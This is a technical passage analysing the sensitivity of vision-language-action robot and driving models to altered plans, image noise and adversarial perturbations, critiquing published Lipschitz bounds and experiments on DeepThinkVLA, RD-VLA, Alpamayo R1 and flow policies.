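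Five recorded episodes of the task "turn on the stove" suggest that changing an object's name in the written plan affects the robot's action when the new object is in the scene. In three episodes, the swap replaced the stove with a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot still turned on the stove. In the other two, the swap named the cream cheese, which was on the table, so that one plan called for turning the knob on the cream cheese. Both times the robot went for the cream cheese and failed. Five episodes of one task are weak evidence, but the pattern fits a policy that combines the plan with what the image shows. If it holds more widely, no single number describes how far a changed word moves the action, since the same replacement can have no effect in one scene and redirect the arm in another.

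The insertion method also duplicates the markers that open and close the plan. In the one state checked, reinserting the model's own plan with these extra markers changed the first action by up to 0.024, compared with 0.092 for the original action's largest translation component. This formatting change could explain some of the differences in success, but it can't explain why success shifted towards a goal named only in the plan.

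### Removing the plan

The evidence that text filters noise is that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 hardly affects DeepThinkVLA's success rate. Trinh and colleagues assign its reasoning stage a constant of about 1.0 and say in a table note that the text acts as a denoiser. They base this on the success rate and don't report how much the plan changes under Gaussian noise. A stage that removes noise would also have a constant below 1, rather than about 1.0.

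Trinh and colleagues' plan-removal test doesn't support the explanation. Noise lowered success by 0.3 points with the plan, to 92.7%, and by 1.5 points with an empty plan, to 91.2%. The advantage of keeping the plan was not statistically significant (p = 0.35 in a paired t-test and 0.59 in a rank test). In the caption to these results, they attribute the robustness to the backbone, not the text.

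With twelve data points per condition, the test could reliably detect only a large effect, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect. An equivalence test gives better evidence that the plan's contribution under noise is within 5 points in either direction (p = 0.021). A reanalysis of 700 paired episodes estimates the advantage at 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 3.5. A large filtering effect on success at this noise level is therefore unlikely.

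But at this noise level, there is very little damage for the plan to prevent. FGSM at 8/255, which reduces DeepThinkVLA's success to 55.8%, would be a much better setting for this test. Removing the text could also cause harm unrelated to filtering, because the model's training data contained nothing like an empty plan.

A wrong plan does more harm than no plan. On undisturbed images, removing the plan lowered performance by 0.3 points, while swapping in the wrong object lowered it by 6.0. The wrong plan does more harm because it contradicts the instruction, which is correct and which the policy still has when the plan is empty.

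### A driving model that explains its path

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) measured text and motion together on a much larger set of scenes. It tested Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters that writes a short explanation and predicts the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points. The model ran on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, each undisturbed and under eight sensor perturbations. Pairing each perturbed run with its undisturbed run gives 15,968 pairs. An explanation counts as changed if even one word differs.

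The model samples its text at a temperature of 0.6, but using the same random seed for both runs removes run-to-run variation. The probability that the two texts differ is at least the total variation distance between their distributions, however the random draws are matched. The share of changed explanations is therefore a rough upper estimate of the average total variation distance for each perturbation.

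| Perturbation | Explanations changed | Paths that moved more than 5 m | Increase in average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 0.06 m |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.01 m |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 31.9% | 34.7% | 0.06 m |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 0.09 m |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 0.07 m |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 39.0% | 51.7% | 0.05 m |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.15 m |
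| Noise, σ = 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 0.30 m |

When the explanation changed, the path moved by 21.82 m on average, against 4.13 m when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define this movement as the Euclidean norm of the difference between two paths, which combines all 64 points. The figures can't be averages per point, because the average distance between the clean and disturbed paths cannot exceed the sum of their average errors, about 4.1 m, while the mean movement over all pairs is 10.2 m. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives a root-mean-square movement of 2.7 m per point with a changed explanation and 0.5 m with an unchanged one. The 5 m threshold then corresponds to about 0.6 m per point, so it doesn't support their comment that such a deviation is enough to cross several lanes.

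Error is a poor measure of sensitivity because a path can move a long way without ending up further from the correct one, particularly if the undisturbed prediction was already about 2 m off. Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that dark images changed 39% of explanations but increased the average error by only 0.05 m, and they conclude that the path stayed close to its undisturbed course. However, 51.7% of the paths moved by more than 5 m.

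The changes in wording were rarely harmless, since 98.9% of the changed explanations had a different action word or object reference. One explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to continuing because nothing needed attention. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that such a pair can have a cosine similarity above 0.85 between sentence embeddings (vectors meant to capture meaning). The similarities of 0.90 to 0.92 that Trinh and colleagues found for DeepThinkVLA's drifted plans are therefore weak evidence that the plans kept their meaning.

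The link between explanation and path is again correlational, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge. The correlation is 0.99 across the eight perturbations, but stronger perturbations would change both the explanation and the path more even if the text had no influence on the path. For individual pairs, the correlation is 0.53. Under the strongest noise, paths with unchanged explanations still moved by 8.6 m in the combined norm, so the image must affect the path other than through the wording. The model also receives the car's recorded motion, which doesn't come from the cameras. In *When and How Severely*, a follow-up with the same model and perturbations, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) state that they left this input undisturbed, which may have kept the paths closer together.

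Suppressing the explanation increased the average error from 2.06 m to 2.33 m, so the text, or the extra computation used to write it, improves the predicted path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also suggest that the explanation protects against noise, because the error grew about 15% more slowly across the four noise levels with it than without it. However, between undisturbed images and the strongest noise level, the error rose by 0.22 m in both cases, from 2.01 to 2.23 m with the explanation and from 2.31 to 2.53 m without it. The explanation also reduced the error slightly less on average under the eight perturbations (0.28 m) than on undisturbed images (0.30 m). These results are evidence that the explanation improves driving in general, but not that it filters out noise.

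### Separating the two paths

There is better evidence that text passes errors on than that it filters them out. Swapping words in the plan changes what the robot does, and perturbing the image changes the words. Neither experiment that removed the text found a clear filtering benefit. It is not known how much of a perturbed image's effect on the robot comes through the text, because the plan edits left the image unchanged, while the image perturbations changed both the text and the image the policy sees directly.

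Exchanging plans between images would separate them. Write v and v′ for the clean and the perturbed image, y and y′ for the plans the model writes from them, and a(v, y) for the action given an image and a plan. Then

a(v′, y′) − a(v, y) = [a(v′, y) − a(v, y)] + [a(v′, y′) − a(v′, y)].

The left bracket is the direct effect of the image with the plan held fixed, and the right bracket is the additional effect of the changed plan. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* provides a way to insert plans, and using that method for all the terms would cancel most of the formatting effect. The right bracket is exactly zero when the plan doesn't change, but it can be large when a single object name in the plan changes. Averaging over images would mix these two cases, so it is more useful to report how often the plan changes and how far the action moves when it does.

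## Reasoning in a latent loop, and whether sensitivity grows with depth

RD-VLA reasons in a latent loop instead of in text. Each pass turns one array of numbers into another, so there are no words for a small disturbance to change, and a finite Lipschitz constant is possible again. But the loop applies the same network block repeatedly, which could compound its sensitivity. If every pass enlarged a disturbance by 20%, twelve passes would enlarge it almost ninefold. Whether this calculation applies depends on where the image enters the loop.

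### One constant raised to the power K

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of one pass through the loop. The product bound gives K passes a combined constant of at most L^K. Trinh and colleagues use this formula as their hypothesis for RD-VLA's reasoning stage. The formula covers perturbations that enter only through the loop's starting state.

A loop that received the image only through its starting state would make a poor reasoning stage. With L = 0.5, twelve passes shrink the difference between any two starting states by a factor of at least 4,096, so the robot would do nearly the same thing whatever the camera showed. With L above 1, the bound grows without limit as passes are added. RD-VLA avoids both problems by supplying the image again at every pass.

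### Where the image enters RD-VLA

Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent-Depth VLA*, divide the part of the model that computes actions into a Prelude, a Recurrent Core and a Coda. All three read features from a 24-layer language model that has processed the camera images and the instruction. Leaving out some scaling factors, the computation is:

S_pre = Prelude(queries, h₁₂)

S_0 = random noise

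x_k = RMSNorm(W [S_(k−1); S_pre])

S_k = R(x_k, [h₂₄; p]), for k = 1 to K

action = W_out RMSNorm(Coda(S_K, [h₂₄; p])).

The Prelude uses eight learned query vectors to collect information from the layer-12 features, h₁₂. Its output S_pre stays fixed while the loop runs. The state S also consists of eight vectors and starts as noise. On each pass, the matrix W combines the previous state with S_pre. The block R then updates the state while attending to the final-layer features h₂₄ and to p, the robot's measurements of its own position. The Coda reads h₂₄ and p again before the last linear layer W_out produces the action.

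The image therefore enters every pass through both S_pre and h₂₄, and also reaches the Coda directly. The starting state contains no information about the image, so two runs that begin from the same noise have identical starting states, and the L^K formula alone would imply that the image has no effect on the action.

### One constant for the state and one for the image

The correct bound needs two constants for each pass. Let γ be the largest factor by which a pass can stretch a change in the incoming state when the image features are fixed. Let C be the largest ratio of the change in the outgoing state to a change in the image features when the incoming state is fixed. Both must hold for every state and feature vector that can occur.

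Write d for the distance between the features of the clean and the perturbed image, and e_k for the distance between the two states after k passes. To get from one run's update to the other's, first exchange the states and then the features. The first exchange moves the result by at most γ e_(k−1) and the second by at most C d, so

e_k ≤ γ e_(k−1) + C d.

With the same starting noise, e_0 = 0. The first pass then gives at most C d, the second (C + γC) d, and so on:

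e_K ≤ C (1 + γ + γ² + ... + γ^(K−1)) d = C (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ) × d.

If γ is exactly 1, the sum is CK. The table sets C to 1 and compares this bound with the L^K formula.

| Passes K | Image at every pass, γ = 0.5 | Image at every pass, γ = 1.2 | Starting state only, L = 0.5 | Starting state only, L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | 0.063 | 2.07 |
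| 8 | 1.99 | 16.5 | 0.0039 | 4.30 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 39.6 | 0.0002 | 8.92 |
| 32 | 2.00 | 1,704 | below 10⁻⁹ | 342 |

With γ = 0.5, the bound for a loop that keeps receiving the image levels off towards 2, because each pass shrinks the disturbance left by earlier passes but adds a new one. With γ = 1.2, the bound grows faster than L^K, because each pass adds a disturbance that all later passes can enlarge.

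Summing over paths bounds the action change by e_K times the Coda's sensitivity to the state, plus a term for the Coda's direct image input. Adding passes doesn't change the second term.

### Sensitivity at a fixed point

If γ is below 1, the state converges to a fixed point S\*, which another pass would leave unchanged. A small feature change Δv then moves the fixed point by some ΔS that satisfies

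ΔS = J_S ΔS + J_v Δv,

where J_S and J_v are the Jacobians of one pass with respect to the state and the features. Solving for ΔS gives

ΔS = (I − J_S)⁻¹ J_v Δv,

where I is the identity matrix. K doesn't appear, so once the loop has converged, further passes make no difference to its sensitivity.

The sensitivity at the fixed point can still be high. The bound there is C/(1 − γ), which for C = 1 is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. A loop that repeatedly replaces a single number s with 0.9s + v settles at s = 10v, so it reaches the bound of 10. A loop that replaces s with −0.9s + v settles at s = v/1.9, so it multiplies v by only about 0.53. The bound is 10 for both loops because it depends on the size of the coefficient of s but not on its sign.

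A loop can also converge when γ is above 1. Suppose each pass turns the state (p, q) into (0.5p + 2q, 0.5q). The spectral norm is 2.12, so L^K allows differences between starting states to grow by a factor of about 8,150 over twelve passes, but they actually shrink to at most 0.012 of their original size. The second number halves at every pass, so it soon adds little to the first. If the features are added to the state at each pass, the two-constant bound after twelve passes is about 7,290, while the true sensitivity is 8.4. Convergence near a fixed point depends on the eigenvalues of J_S, which here are both 0.5, so a spectral norm above 1 doesn't show that sensitivity grows with depth.

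RD-VLA's training encourages convergence but does not enforce it. Tur and colleagues drew a random number of passes for each training step, with a mean parameter of 32, so that the model would learn to reach a steady state from any starting noise. The trained model completed 8.4% of the LIBERO tasks with 1 pass, 40.5% with 2, 84.1% with 4, 92.6% with 8, 93.0% with 12 and 92.1% with 32. These results are consistent with the actions having nearly settled after about eight passes.

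The RD-VLA experiments with adaptive stopping give a rough rate of convergence. The loop ended once the squared distance between two successive action predictions fell below a threshold, which took 3.38 passes on average for a threshold of 0.01 and 10.58 for 0.0001. The distance itself therefore fell by a factor of 10 over about 7.2 more passes, so each change was about 0.73 times the previous one. This is a typical rate on undisturbed images and does not establish an upper bound on γ, but it is the best available evidence that disturbances of the state die out in RD-VLA.

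### Jumps from adaptive stopping

Adaptive stopping saves computation but makes the action jump when the number of passes changes. Because that number is an integer, it must switch abruptly at some point, for example from six to seven, even when the image changes gradually.

For example, suppose a loop starts at s = 0, replaces s with 0.5s + v on each pass, and outputs the final s as the action. Each step, or change in s, is half the previous one. The loop stops when the squared step falls below 0.001, which happens when the step falls below 0.0316. For v = 1.011 it stops at the sixth pass, and for v = 1.013 at the seventh. At the switch, near v = 1.012, the output jumps from 1.992 to 2.008. No finite Lipschitz constant holds across this jump, but the jump is only 0.016. If the steps keep shrinking, the jump is always smaller than the square root of the threshold.

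The model predicts a block of several actions at a time, and Tur and colleagues also let the number of passes determine how much of the block the robot executes. If the loop needs more passes than a set limit, the robot executes only a short part of the block before it takes its next picture. An image change that adds one pass can therefore change when the robot takes that picture while leaving the next action almost the same, and a Lipschitz constant for one action does not measure this change in timing.

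A fixed number of passes avoids both kinds of jump. The clean and perturbed runs must also start from the same noise. Otherwise their initial states would differ, and if each pass multiplies that difference by 0.73, about 28% of it would remain after four passes and about 2% after twelve.

### Does a longer chain of reasoning suppress disturbances?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, apply the same recursion to language models that reason step by step. They represent the question as a vector x and the state after step k as h_k, with

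h_1 = f(0, x) and h_k = f(h_(k−1), x).

With the constants γ and C defined as above, their first theorem bounds the change in the final state, for a change in x of length ‖δ‖, by

( Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ) ) ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest ratio between the change after the first step and ‖δ‖. They assume that γ is below 1 and conclude that the bound falls as K grows, so more reasoning steps make the output more robust.

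The conclusion contradicts their own definitions. The factor in brackets can be rewritten as

C/(1 − γ) + ( A − C/(1 − γ) ) γ^K.

Since γ^K shrinks as K grows, the bound rises with K if A is less than C/(1 − γ). The first step starts from state 0 for both questions and only x differs, so by the definition of C the resulting states differ by at most C‖δ‖. A is therefore at most C, which is less than C/(1 − γ) for any γ between 0 and 1, so the bound always rises. With A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound is 1.50 after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.94 after four, and approaches 2.

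The extra term Aγ^K comes from a slip in the proof. Wang and colleagues first derive a bound containing γ^K times the initial disturbance, which is zero because both runs start from 0. They then replace the initial disturbance with the disturbance after the first step. This only loosens the bound, so the theorem remains valid. Without the extra term, the bound is C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ), as derived for RD-VLA.

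The mistake carries over to their second theorem, which gives a safe radius for linear self-attention (attention without softmax). Substituting their value of C into the first theorem produces a negative term in γ^K, which makes the radius shrink with depth. The published formula omits this term, so the radius appears to grow.

More steps would lower the bound if the starting state already carried a large disturbance. With A = 5, C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound falls from 3.5 after one step towards 2 as steps are added. This could happen if an encoder wrote a very sensitive first guess into the state, but not if the loop starts from zero or from the same noise.

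Wang and colleagues also infer that even infinitely many steps cannot eliminate the effect of a perturbation, because the bound approaches C/(1 − γ) rather than zero. That doesn't follow either, since the effect can be zero even when its upper bound is positive.

Their experiments are separate evidence that longer reasoning might help. They asked four language models questions from three benchmarks, with 11 to 29 different prompts per model and benchmark, and used entropy to measure how widely the answers to each question varied. This variation generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose, then levelled off. They found a similar pattern when they instructed the models to use between 1 and 16 steps.

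The evidence that extra steps reduce sensitivity is weak. The main curves combine all four models, and the models trained for long reasoning are also the more capable ones. On the MATH benchmark, the average variation was 0.097 for Qwen3 and 0.475 for Llama 2. This difference could produce a downward trend even if extra steps had no effect within either model. The measure also doesn't divide the change in the answers by the change in the prompt, so it doesn't estimate a Lipschitz constant. The models decoded greedily, so the assumed finite constants don't apply to the written text.

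To support the assumption that γ is below 1, Wang and colleagues fitted it to their data and obtained values from 0.014 to 0.896. But the fit treats the upper bound as an equality, which is correct only if every step stretches every disturbance as far as possible. Otherwise the fitted value describes the shape of a curve, and the true γ can be above 1.

### The depth test on RD-VLA

Trinh and colleagues tested the opposite expectation, that sensitivity compounds with depth. RD-VLA's average amplification is 8.22 times that of OpenVLA-OFT. They attributed this whole ratio to the loop and took its twelfth root, which gives a factor of 1.192 per pass. At that rate, twelve passes would amplify a disturbance 1.192⁴ = 2.02 times as much as eight.

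They then ran RD-VLA with 4, 8 and 12 passes without retraining it. At each depth they attacked the images with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, computing gradients through all the passes, and compared the actions with those of clean episodes at the same depth.

| Passes | Success on clean images | Success under attack | Mean amplification ratio (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 48.68 ± 0.62 |
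| 8 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 48.70 ± 0.41 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0.0% | 48.96 ± 0.30 |

The ratio between twelve and eight passes is 1.005, far from 2.02. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the amplification doesn't accumulate over passes. They attribute it to the encoder and to the fixed point the loop reaches, and suggest smoothing these instead of reducing the number of passes.

They base the conclusion on comparing 8 and 12 passes, because they describe the model as trained at 12 and treat 4 as outside its normal range. Tur and colleagues report that training depths were random and typically much larger than 12, so the two descriptions conflict unless they refer to different checkpoints. Either way, the lower success with 4 passes suggests that the actions have not settled by then.

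The test refutes the hypothesis that the measured action change grows by 19.2% with each pass, but not the L^K bound, which limits how much the loop can amplify and is compatible with no growth. The hypothesis also described RD-VLA poorly, since the image enters at every pass. If we treat the two-constant formula as exact and set γ = 1.192, the predicted ratio is 2.35.

Saturation is a more serious problem. Trinh and colleagues also ran the attack at half strength with twelve passes. The mean action change was 1.510 at ε = 4/255 and 1.536 at 8/255, so doubling the perturbation increased the response by less than 2%. The amplification ratio fell from about 96 to 49 because its denominator doubled. At 8/255, the mean action change was also about 1.53 with eight passes and with four. If the response is already at its ceiling, a loop that amplifies small disturbances twice as strongly produces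 almost the same action change.

A toy loop shows how much this can hide. The state s starts at 0, and each pass replaces it with tanh(2s + v), where v = 0 represents the clean image. The table gives the change in s for different perturbations v.

| Perturbation v | After 4 passes | After 8 passes | After 12 passes | 12 passes relative to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
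| 0.25 | 0.968 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.248 | 0.946 | 3.8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000015 | 0.000255 | 0.004095 | 16.1 |

For tiny perturbations, each pass roughly doubles the disturbance and adds a new one, so twelve passes amplify about 16 times as much as eight. Testing only perturbations of size 0.25 and 0.5 would show no effect of depth or perturbation size, which is what Trinh and colleagues found. RD-VLA probably doesn't behave like this loop, because its predictions on clean images converge. But that evidence comes from the stopping experiments, and the depth test adds little to it.

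Trinh and colleagues interpret the saturation as a sign that strong perturbations push the loop towards an attractor, a state it approaches from many starting points. The toy loop has attractors near 0.96 and −0.96 when v is close to zero. For RD-VLA, a simpler possible explanation is that the ceiling of about 1.5 is the typical difference between the actions of two robots in different situations. Trinh and colleagues again compared separate clean and attacked episodes, so the cameras may have seen different scenes. The reported gripper drift adds up to about 74 metres per episode. If this is the distance between the two grippers summed over at most 300 steps, the grippers were on average at least 25 cm apart.

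Trinh and colleagues point out that the size of the action change can't rank the severity of attacks at or above 4/255. For the same reason, it can't rank the sensitivity of loops with different numbers of passes.

### A sweep at smaller perturbations

A better test would use perturbations small enough for the action change to be proportional to their size. Halving ε until the amplification ratio stops changing would find this range. It may lie below 1/255, but images in simulation can take fractional pixel values. Both runs should start from the same noise, and each comparison should use a single action computed from the same recorded scene, so that diverging episodes can't affect the result. Power iteration on the full Jacobian at each depth would directly measure the limit of infinitely small perturbations.

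We would expect the following ratios if each pass multiplied disturbances by a fixed number and the Coda's direct image input had no effect. That input adds the same amount at every depth, so it would usually bring the ratios closer to 1.

| Assumption | 12 passes relative to 8 | 12 passes relative to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state only, factor 1.192 per pass | 2.02 | 4.08 |
| Image at every pass, γ = 1.192 | 2.35 | 7.09 |
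| Image at every pass, γ = 0.73 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| Measured in saturation at 8/255 | 1.005 | 1.006 |

At the rate estimated from the stopping experiments, sensitivity would rise 6% between eight and twelve passes and 36% between four and twelve. Increases close to these would confirm that sensitivity grows over the loop's first passes and then levels off. Ratios of 2 or more would mean that the published test missed real growth. If the ratios stayed at 1.00 even for small perturbations, that would greatly strengthen the case for Trinh and colleagues' reading.

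Even then, comparing 8 with 12 passes couldn't separate the encoder's contribution from the loop's, because a converged loop can amplify the features even though further passes add nothing. With γ = 0.73 and C = 1, it can amplify them by up to 1/(1 − 0.73) = 3.7. Measuring the sensitivity after a single pass would help, because the bound for the loop is then C instead of C/(1 − γ). The robot fails most tasks with one pass, but the Jacobian can still be computed.

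A first step that takes less compute would be to repeat the sweep with Gaussian noise, which needs no gradients. The figure of 1.192 also came from Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.2 the mean action change was 0.92, well below the ceiling of about 1.5, and at σ = 0.01 RD-VLA still completed 87.5% of its tasks.

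## The action stage: continuous outputs, action tokens and generated trajectories

Trinh and colleagues publish a different kind of constant for the action stage of each of three models. OpenVLA-OFT's 856 is a product over a four-layer network, RD-VLA's 0.091 is the spectral norm of a single matrix, and DeepThinkVLA's 0.001 is the spacing between neighbouring action values. Many other policies generate actions from random noise, so their action stage has two constants, one for the observation and one for the noise.

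### A four-layer head with continuous outputs

The action head of OpenVLA-OFT reduces 28,672 values to 4,096, passes them through two residual blocks and then computes the seven numbers of the action. Trinh and colleagues estimated the spectral norm of each weight matrix with 100 rounds of power iteration. They found 22.67 for the first layer, 8.00 and 8.15 for the blocks and 0.46 for the last layer.

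Each residual block contributes 1 plus the norm of its learned branch, because a copy of its input skips the branch. The bound for the whole head is therefore

22.67 × 9.00 × 9.15 × 0.46 ≈ 856

with the unrounded factors. Trinh and colleagues call it a loose worst-case bound.

The figure is an upper bound only if the head contains nothing but these weight matrices, the additions and activation functions such as ReLU. The formula has no factor for normalisation layers, which residual networks often place before each weight matrix. A LayerNorm with learned scales of 1 multiplies a small change by up to 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the values it receives. Suppose one LayerNorm precedes each of the four matrices. If s never falls below 0.5, the bound becomes

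(2 × 22.67) × (1 + 2 × 8.00) × (1 + 2 × 8.15) × (2 × 0.46) ≈ 12,000.

If s never falls below 2, the same calculation gives 66. Anyone who wants to use 856 as a proved bound should therefore first check the head's code for normalisation layers.

### One layer of a longer head

RD-VLA's figure of 0.091 is the spectral norm of its last weight matrix, which turns 896 values into seven. The published figure does not cover the Coda, which reads the image features again, or the RMSNorm layer, although both come before that matrix in the action stage. If the vector leaving the Coda has a root mean square of 0.05, the normalisation and the last matrix together have a Lipschitz constant of up to 0.091/0.05 = 1.8, so they can amplify a change in their input even though the matrix alone would shrink it.

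The matrix limits how far apart two actions can be. With learned scales of 1, the output of RMSNorm always has length √896, or about 29.9. The matrix maps that output to a vector of length at most 2.7, so two actions can be at most 5.4 apart, however strongly the earlier layers amplify a disturbance. Under PGD, the largest single-step change in an episode averaged about 2.6. Such a cap limits the size of the response to large perturbations but not the sensitivity to small ones.

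### Why a bin width is not a Lipschitz constant

DeepThinkVLA divides the range from −1 to 1 into 2,048 bins for each of the seven action numbers and outputs one token per number to identify its bin. Each bin is 2/2048 ≈ 0.001 wide. Trinh and colleagues use this width as the action constant because a shift of one bin changes the action by that much.

But the bin width is the smallest possible change in the action, while a Lipschitz constant limits the largest change per unit change in the input. Splitting every bin in two would halve the published figure without making the policy any harder to disturb. Choosing the highest-scoring bin has no finite Lipschitz constant, for the same reason that choosing a word has none. If the bins at −0.5 and 0.5 have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the image can move the action by 1.0, or 1,024 bins. Under the weakest FGSM attack, the mean change in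 DeepThinkVLA's action was 0.52, equivalent to more than 500 bins in one dimension.

The width does matter as a rounding error. Replacing a number with the centre of its bin shifts it by at most 0.0005, and seven numbers together by at most 0.0013. If a continuous head with constant L rounded its output in this way, two actions would differ by at most

L ‖δ‖ + 0.0026.

The extra term is negligible at an action tolerance of 0.14. This bound is for a continuous head whose output is rounded, so it doesn't apply to a model that scores each bin separately.

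Outputting the average of all bin centres, weighted by their probabilities, removes the jumps. The bins span a range of 2, so by the earlier softmax bound the average moves by at most η if no score changes by more than η. However, the average may be a bad action. If −0.5 steers left around an obstacle and 0.5 steers right, splitting the probability equally between them gives an average of 0, which steers into the obstacle.

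### Generating an action from noise

Diffusion and flow heads avoid this averaging by sampling. A flow head starts from a vector of random noise z and gradually turns it into an action. A network supplies a velocity b_t(a | o) for the current value a at time t, given the observation o, and the head follows

da/dt = b_t(a | o)

from a = z at t = 0 to the finished action at t = 1. Some diffusion samplers have the same form. The observation enters at every moment, as the image does in RD-VLA's loop, and the same kind of argument gives a bound.

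Let A be the largest factor by which a change in a can change the velocity, and B the largest factor for a change in o. Take two runs whose observations are d apart and whose noise vectors are e_0 apart. The distance e between the runs then grows at a rate of at most Ae + Bd. Solving for the distance at t = 1 gives

e_1 ≤ exp(A) × e_0 + B (exp(A) − 1)/A × d.

The factor exp(A) bounds the sensitivity to the noise, and the factor in front of d bounds the sensitivity to the observation. For A = 3 and B = 1, these bounds are 20.1 and 6.4. In practice, the software takes a finite number of steps N, and each step is one pass of a loop with γ = 1 + A/N and C = B/N. With nine steps, Pan and colleagues' default, the bounds are 13.3 and 4.1.

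The exponential can be far too large because A ignores whether the velocities pull two runs together or push them apart. Suppose the correct actions for each observation follow a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and a standard deviation of 0.1. The exact flow then ends at

a = μ(o) + 0.1 z.

The flow's sensitivity to the noise is 0.1. The flow mostly shrinks the noise, from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.1, but the exponential bound counts this shrinking as stretching. Even when A is allowed to vary over time, the bound on the noise sensitivity is 10.1, about 100 times too high.

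The two sensitivities need separate measurements. In the example, if μ has a slope of 5, the action moves 5 units per unit of observation but only 0.1 per unit of noise. An engineer who samples many actions for one image and finds them close together still doesn't know how much they would move if the image changed.

### A tighter bound when the actions form one cluster

Pan and colleagues prove a bound without the exponential for distributions that are κ-log-concave. Such a distribution has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as a normal distribution with variance 1/κ. If L is the largest sensitivity of the velocity to the observation, the finished action has a constant of at most

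L √(1 + 1/κ)

with respect to the observation.

Their proof relies on a limit on how fast the velocity can push two runs apart, but wrongly treats it as a bound on the norm of the velocity's Jacobian. The limit is −1 at t = 0, and a norm is never negative. The theorem still holds, because the distance between two runs depends only on how fast they move apart along the line between them. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1, κ is 100, and the corrected argument gives a noise sensitivity of at most 1/√κ = 0.1, which is exact.

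Pan and colleagues conclude that extra integration steps do not let a flow policy respond much more sharply to the observation than its velocity network does. The theorem supports this for a single cluster of actions, but its bound on the policy's own sensitivity can be loose. In the example, the velocity's sensitivity to the observation peaks at 5.5 times the slope of μ, near t = 0.9, so the bound is about 5.5 times too high. The theorem also describes the exact flow, with infinitely many steps. Computing a safe radius for a trained policy requires constants for the trained network, and without further assumptions only the exponential bound is available for that network.

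### Measured ratios for regression and flow policies

Pan and colleagues also measured how much perturbations change the actions of trained flow policies and of regression policies, which use the same architectures but predict one action directly. For each task they picked 100 states in which the demonstrated actions were most ambiguous. Then, 64 times in each state, they added Gaussian noise to the expert's action, ran the simulator for one step and gave the resulting observation to the policy. Perturbing the action instead of the observation ensures that every observation is physically possible. They divided each change in the policy's action by the length of the added noise and averaged the largest ratio from each state.

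The table gives results for policies that receive positions directly instead of images. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Kitchen has several household subtasks, and Tool-Hang requires precise insertion. Chi-UNet is a convolutional network, and the other two architectures are transformers.

| Task | Architecture | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Chi-UNet | 0.85 ± 0.58 | 0.31 ± 0.01 |
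| Push-T | Sudeep-DiT | 0.52 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.02 |
| Push-T | Chi-Transformer | 1.33 ± 1.14 | 0.82 ± 0.26 |
| Kitchen | Chi-UNet | 13.47 ± 2.80 | 13.31 ± 4.13 |
| Kitchen | Sudeep-DiT | 15.37 ± 3.69 | 12.54 ± 5.09 |
| Kitchen | Chi-Transformer | 13.37 ± 4.00 | 11.44 ± 4.10 |
| Tool-Hang | Chi-UNet | 1.63 ± 0.79 | 1.53 ± 1.01 |
| Tool-Hang | Sudeep-DiT | 1.86 ± 0.81 | 1.34 ± 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | Chi-Transformer | 1.76 ± 1.02 | 1.40 ± 0.99 |

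Flow policies have the lower ratio in all nine rows and in the averages for camera images (0.20 against 0.55 on Push-T and 1.37 against 1.65 on Tool-Hang). The ranges overlap in eight of the nine rows, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the results are good evidence against the idea that flow policies succeed because they can react more sharply.

Pan and colleagues call these ratios Lipschitz constants, but they divide by the noise added to the previous action, not by the change in the observation. Each ratio therefore combines the policy's sensitivity with the simulator's. If noise of length 0.1 moves the observation by 0.02 and the policy multiplies that by 5, the action changes by 0.1 and the ratio is 1, although the policy's sensitivity is 5. Comparing regression with flow is still fair within a task, since both are tested with the same perturbations, but comparing tasks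 is not fair because Kitchen's high values may come from the simulator or from the scaling of its observations.

Another problem is that the published algorithm subtracts the expert's action in the starting state, although the policy's own action for the undisturbed next observation would be expected there. This may be a notation error. If the code does the same, the ratios also include prediction errors and the normal change in action from one step to the next, so even a policy that ignored its observations would get a positive score.

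### Smoothness and several valid actions

An expert's actions may form several separate clusters, or modes. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a sampler with a small Lipschitz constant from noise to action cannot give substantial probability to many modes that lie far apart.

The case of two modes shows why. Suppose the modes are a distance Δ apart, the noise is a single standard normal number, and each mode should receive at least 40% of the samples. Then at most 20% of the samples can land in neither mode. The widest strip of noise values around zero with that probability runs from −0.253 to 0.253. The action has to cross the whole gap within this strip, which is 0.507 wide, so the Lipschitz constant must be at least Δ/0.507 = 1.97Δ. The same lower bound holds for noise with more dimensions.

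Samples from inside the strip land between the modes, where the action may be invalid. If the strip is centred on zero, about 20% of samples land there at a Lipschitz constant of 2Δ, and about 2% at 20Δ. A policy that covers both modes with almost no invalid actions therefore cannot be smooth in its noise.

The general formula from Datres and colleagues covers any number of modes. It limits the number that each receive a probability above τ to

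1 + [2(√(2π) |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) τ)] × L/Δ,

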